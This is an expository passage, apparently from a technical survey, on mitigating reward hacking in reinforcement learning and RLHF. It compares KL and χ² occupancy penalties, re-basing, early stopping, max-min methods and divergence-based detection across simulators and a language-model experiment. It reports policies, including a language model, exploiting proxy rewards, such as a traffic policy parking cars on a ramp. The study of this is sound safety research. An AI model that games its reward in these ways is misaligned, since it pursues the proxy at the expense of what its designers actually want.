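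In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, re-basing did better than this calculation suggests. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. Measured by that reward model, re-basing raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62 to 78 per cent for one model, and it also helped two others. The fourth scored about the same either way. They tested weaker penalties on one model, and no fixed coefficient matched re-basing, nor did one that fell over time. They attribute the benefit to the path that training takes. Towards the end of each round, the policy settles where small changes to its parameters barely affect the proxy, and the proxy is more accurate there. This is a reason to expect good results from re-basing, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

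Results are less favourable when a round ends with an over-optimised policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares ways to start each of four rounds in which the reward model also receives new labels. Starting from the previous round's policy carried its KL forward, and policies that had over-optimised did not recover. Their average score on the reward model standing in for the true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original base policy was the most robust option, but it limited how far the policy could improve. A mixture of the two improved steadily on average but did not recover the worst runs. A designer who wants to re-base should therefore check each new policy against human judgements before adopting it, and keep measuring the total shift from the original base policy.

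## Experiments on penalising occupancy shift

One way to use the bounds in training is to subtract a multiple of the occupancy divergence from the proxy return. But training then relies on noisy estimates of this divergence and may never find the policy with the highest penalised return. Whether an occupancy penalty prevents reward hacking is therefore partly an empirical question. Researchers test it in environments where they can compute the true reward but train only on the proxy.

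### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in the same five environments where they had checked the proxy's correlation with the true reward. Three of these, the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, come from Pan and colleagues' benchmark.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging | Speed, acceleration, distance between cars | The same, with commute time in place of speed | Imitation of a standard model of human drivers |
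| Pandemic policy | Infections, strictness of the rules, abruptness of changes | The same, plus political cost | Imitation of real governments' and hand-written strategies |
| Insulin dosing | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk from glucose levels | Imitation of a controller tuned by the simulator's designers |
| Tomato grid | Watered tomatoes, plus a large bonus at the sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10 per cent random actions |
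| Language model | Scores from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Scores from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example responses |

The tomato grid's base policy is unrealistic because it was trained on the true reward. A penalty that pulls a new policy towards it therefore passes on information that a designer would not have. The base policies in the three simulators are closer to what a designer could obtain.

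For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients, trained five policies per coefficient with different random seeds, and reported the median true return. The occupancy penalties use their algorithm ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), which estimates density ratios with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the optimised policy's visits from the base policy's. In the three simulators, every run starts from the base policy. They also tuned the other training settings so that reward hacking would occur without a penalty. This makes the experiments a fair test of whether a penalty prevents hacking, but they don't show how often hacking would occur under ordinary settings.

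### Results against the base policy

The table gives the median true return at the best coefficient for each penalty. For occupancy, it gives the better of the state-only and state-action versions. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
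| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | 7.62 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Policies trained with an occupancy penalty earned more true reward than the base policy in all four environments, while policies trained without a penalty earned far less. Occupancy and action penalties differed most in insulin dosing, where the best occupancy penalty closed 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Action penalties prevented the large drop in true reward there but did not improve on the base policy.

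Penalising occupancy had a smaller advantage in the traffic environment, where action KL closed 70 per cent of the gap and occupancy χ² closed 84 per cent. A designer with only an action penalty would therefore have got most of the benefit. A χ² penalty on state-only occupancy did worse than either, at −2.18. The true reward in traffic includes acceleration, which the policy chooses as its action, so the bound for state-only occupancy does not strictly apply. In the pandemic simulator, the state-only version was the better of the two occupancy penalties, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

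### The language model

The language-model experiment uses single responses, for which occupancy and action penalties are the same, so it compares only KL with χ². Training without a penalty lowered the true return from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation across the KL seeds.

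The χ² and KL penalties differ more in reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the trained models' responses with the base policy's. With χ², the five trained models won between 52.0 and 54.0 per cent of comparisons. With KL, the range was 11.9 to 53.8 per cent, because one seed ended in reward hacking. The χ² penalty was also less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. Its median beat the base policy over a hundredfold range of coefficients, from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL's median did so at only two of the nine coefficients tried, 0.025 and 0.08.

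The models are small, and even the successful runs improved on the base policy only slightly. The true reward is also a stand-in, computed by a reward model with 8 billion parameters. That model is presumably more accurate than the 70-million-parameter proxy, but both were trained on preference data and may share some errors. If a policy exploited a shared error, its "true" return would rise. The comparisons by GPT-4o-mini are a partial check, since it is a separate model.

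### Choosing the coefficient

The best-coefficient results rely on the hidden true reward, and picking the best of many noisy medians flatters every method a little. One can avoid both problems by counting how many of the coefficients that Laidlaw and colleagues tried gave a median above the base policy's return. For the seven χ² coefficients in each environment, the counts are:

| | Action χ² | State-only occupancy χ² | State-action occupancy χ² |
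|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pandemic | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Insulin | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Tomato | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total of 28 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The counts depend on which coefficients the researchers tried, but they support the same ranking. They also show that, even with the better penalty, a designer who picked one of these coefficients at random would often have got a policy worse than the base policy.

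In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the coefficient without the true reward. The designer trains policies at increasing coefficients and picks the one at which the divergence falls most compared with the next smaller coefficient. The idea is that a sudden fall marks the point where the policy gives up the exploit. They tested it with KL penalties:

| | Base policy | Action KL, best coefficient | Action KL, chosen by rule | State-action occupancy KL, best coefficient | State-action occupancy KL, chosen by rule |
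|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −55.10 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −23.10 | −11.73 | −11.88 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −73.4 | −459.9 | −48.9 | −181.7 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 6.33 | 4.59 | 7.32 | 6.84 |

With the occupancy penalty, the rule worked in three environments, but in insulin dosing it chose a policy with a return of −181.7, two and a half times as bad as the base policy's. With the action penalty, it chose a policy worse than the base policy every time. These results are evidence that occupancy divergence tracks the exploit more closely than action divergence does, but the rule is not safe enough to use alone.

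In insulin dosing, the median return fell from −49.6 to −127.3 as the coefficient on state-action occupancy KL rose from 0.03 to 0.3, ending well below the base policy's −72.6. In theory, a large enough coefficient should keep the policy near the base policy. These runs started at the base policy, where the penalty is zero, but training moved them away from it. A likely cause is that a large coefficient also multiplies the errors in the discriminator's estimates, so the policy learns from noise. The bound guarantees a small loss of true reward only if the policy's actual divergence is small, and these runs show that a large coefficient does not ensure this.

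### Predicting reward hacking from divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether they could use divergence to detect hacking as it happens. They divided each training run into ten segments and recorded both kinds of KL for each. They counted a segment as hacking if the policy had a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the base policy.

They measured how well divergence predicts hacking by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen hacking segment has a higher divergence than a randomly chosen segment without hacking. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

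| | Occupancy KL | Action KL |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Tomato | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Occupancy KL was the better predictor in all four environments, though action KL was nearly as good in traffic. The large gap in insulin dosing is consistent with how small changes in dose accumulate.

Many of these cases were probably easy to detect. In the traffic environment, hacking makes the true return about 25 times worse, and a policy that parks cars on a ramp indefinitely is far from normal driving by almost any measure. Milder hacking, in which the true return falls slightly below the base policy's, would be harder to detect. A high area under the curve also shows only that some threshold separates the two groups. To find that threshold in a new environment, a designer would need examples of hacking and a way to recognise them.

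### Stopping early

A designer could also train without a penalty and stop before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues proposed a stopping rule, but Laidlaw and colleagues tested the best result any such rule could achieve by training on the proxy alone and picking the iteration with the highest true return.

Even with this advantage, early stopping scored −2.24 in traffic and −78.3 in insulin dosing, about the same as the base policy. In the tomato grid it scored 6.82, compared with 7.62 for the best occupancy KL penalty. It did better than the penalty in the pandemic simulator, scoring −9.18 against −10.24, although its standard deviation was 3.86. The comparison is reasonably fair, because both methods used the true reward to choose a setting. The results suggest that in traffic and insulin dosing, unpenalised training produces hardly any good policies before it reaches the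 exploit, so no stopping rule could have found one.

### Pushing a policy away from a known exploit

A designer who has no base policy but has seen a policy hack the reward could reward a new policy for differing from that one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this by reversing the sign of the KL penalty and measuring the divergence from the hacking policy.

| | Base policy | Hacking policy | Away in actions | Away in state-only occupancy | Away in state-action occupancy |
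|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −58.23 | −1.10 | −1.07 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −8.35 | −14.28 | −14.23 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −10.4 | −186.1 | −93.1 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 1.98 | 5.32 | 5.59 |

Pushing the policy's occupancy away from the hacking policy's greatly improved on the hacking policy in every environment, and in traffic it did better than any penalty that pulled towards the base policy. In the other three environments, it did worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as avoiding reward hacking, but under the definition that compares a policy with the base policy, it avoids only the original exploit.

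Moving away in actions failed completely in traffic and in the tomato grid, but gave the best results in the other two environments. For insulin, ten of the 14 coefficients gave a median return near −10.4, but at nine of those ten the standard deviation across seeds was above 80, so some seeds did very badly. The table shows the only one of the ten at which all five seeds agreed. A return of −10.4 is much better than the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Either that training stopped far short of the best policy, or the simulator's measure of health can itself be exploited.

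The results are erratic, which is unsurprising because no bound supports this method. Being far from one bad policy does not limit the loss of true reward, since the new policy may be bad in a different way.

### A second group's results

Liu and colleagues repeated the χ² experiments in the same five environments, using the published ORPO code and base policies. They compared ORPO with their own max-min method, which maximises the exact worst-case return, and with a linear version of that method for rewards made of known features. Because ORPO updates its discriminator only a few times per iteration, they also added a version that trains it more thoroughly. The extra training raised the running time from about 7 to 37 hours in insulin dosing and from 5 to 10 hours in traffic.

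These are their true returns, with insulin again in thousands:

| | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Insulin | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

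The traffic figures are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose base policy returned −2,280, so only comparisons within each table are meaningful. ORPO again beat the base policy in four environments. For the language model, it also beat the common alternative of averaging the scores of five small reward models, an approach that returned 16.12.

In the pandemic simulator, ORPO's true return ended below the base policy's while its proxy return rose from −12.01 to −10.61, which is reward hacking. The true reward differs from the proxy only by the political cost. The base policy's true and proxy returns are equal to two decimal places, so it practically never incurs that cost, and the proxy is almost perfect in the states and actions it visits. ORPO's policy must therefore have lost true reward in states and actions that the base policy hardly ever visits, where a χ²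 penalty should be strongest. Yet the discriminator did not mark any of them as unvisited. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have been undertrained or unable to recognise rare events.

Training the discriminator more thoroughly fixed this case, and in traffic it halved the time spent in unvisited states and actions. But it lowered the true return in traffic and the tomato grid. So part of ORPO's success there may have come from underestimating the shift, which let the policy move further than an accurate penalty would have.

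### Returns in the worst case

Liu and colleagues also calculated each policy's worst-case return at the correlation they selected. The results are in standard deviations relative to the base policy and exclude states and actions that the base policy never visits.

| | Assumed correlation | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
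| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

Max-min did best in every environment except the tomato grid, partly because it is the only method here that optimises this quantity.

ORPO's result in traffic implies a χ² divergence of about 400 million by the exact worst-case formula, even though training penalised χ². At that divergence, a policy would need a proxy gain of about 19,600 standard deviations to guarantee a gain in true reward, and ORPO's proxy gain was 3.4. The divergence estimate may be unreliable, because a few extreme discriminator outputs can dominate it. But unless it is wrong by several orders of magnitude, the improvement in traffic happened far outside the range where the theorem guarantees one. The same holds for max-min in traffic, which had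 a proxy gain of 3.6 standard deviations and would have needed about 270. The experiments therefore support the penalty as a practical method but do not confirm the guarantee that motivated it.

Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each level of correlation and averaged each policy's return over them. In traffic and the pandemic simulator, max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, and the base policy had the lowest average. This is better evidence of robustness than a test on a single true reward, although every reward in the sample is a non-negative weighted sum of the same few features.

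### Sensitivity to the assumed correlation

Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. For ORPO, they used the theorem to convert each correlation into a coefficient. This comes closest to testing the theory as a designer would use it, and the results are mixed. The table shows how many of the nine policies beat the base policy on true return.

| | ORPO | Max-min |
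|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 | 2 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 3 |
| Insulin | 6 | 3 |
| Tomato | 0 | 5 |
| Total of 36 | 15 | 13 |

ORPO's failure in the tomato grid is hard to explain. Liu and colleagues obtained returns between 0.11 and 0.84 at coefficients between 0.021 and 0.050, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues reported returns of 8.61 and 7.99 for state-action occupancy at coefficients of 0.025 and 0.05. Since both groups used the same code, an unreported difference in set-up must have a large effect.

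Assuming a low correlation did not make max-min safe either. At a correlation of 0.1, the most cautious setting, max-min returned −169.3 in insulin dosing, compared with −79.7 for the base policy. ORPO failed similarly in the same environment at large coefficients.

One clear practical advantage of max-min is that every policy Liu and colleagues selected by worst-case return beat the base policy. In their tomato grid results, worst-case return was better at 0.2 than at the 0.4 they selected, but the policy trained at 0.2 also beat the base policy, with a return of 7.79. In insulin dosing, selecting by worst-case return sacrificed some true reward. The selected policy returned −48.2, while the one trained at 0.8 returned −33.3.

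### A test in other gridworlds

Both groups used the same environments, so their agreement cannot show that the results extend to other environments. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a separate test in four gridworlds, one of which also involves watering tomatoes. For each of ten seeds, the researchers trained three policies: a safe one that served as the base policy, one that hacked the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. They estimated occupancy measures and proxy returns from 1,000 runs of each policy, then checked whether any coefficient on an occupancy KL or √χ² penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

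The condition for such a coefficient to exist is simple. Let G be a policy's proxy gain over the base policy and D its divergence, and suppose that the hacking policy has the larger proxy gain. The good policy scores above the base policy only if the coefficient is below G_good/D_good. It scores above the hacking policy only if the coefficient times (D_hack − D_good) exceeds G_hack − G_good. Some coefficient satisfies both requirements exactly when

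G_good/D_good > G_hack/D_hack.

So the penalty can reject the exploit and keep the good policy only if the good policy earns more proxy reward per unit of divergence. If the good policy gains 2 at a divergence of 1 and the exploit gains 10 at a divergence of 4, the ratios are 2 and 2.5, so any coefficient large enough to reject the exploit also rejects the good policy. With √χ² as the divergence, the same ratio, up to a constant, determines whether a gain in a correlated proxy guarantees a gain in true reward.

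In many cases, the researchers found that no suitable coefficient existed, a limitation that better tuning cannot overcome. However, the test is stricter than a designer needs. It compares only three finished policies, whereas penalised training could produce an intermediate policy that beats the base policy without matching the one trained on the true reward. The gridworlds are also small, and the researchers ran the test in a paper that proposes a different remedy.
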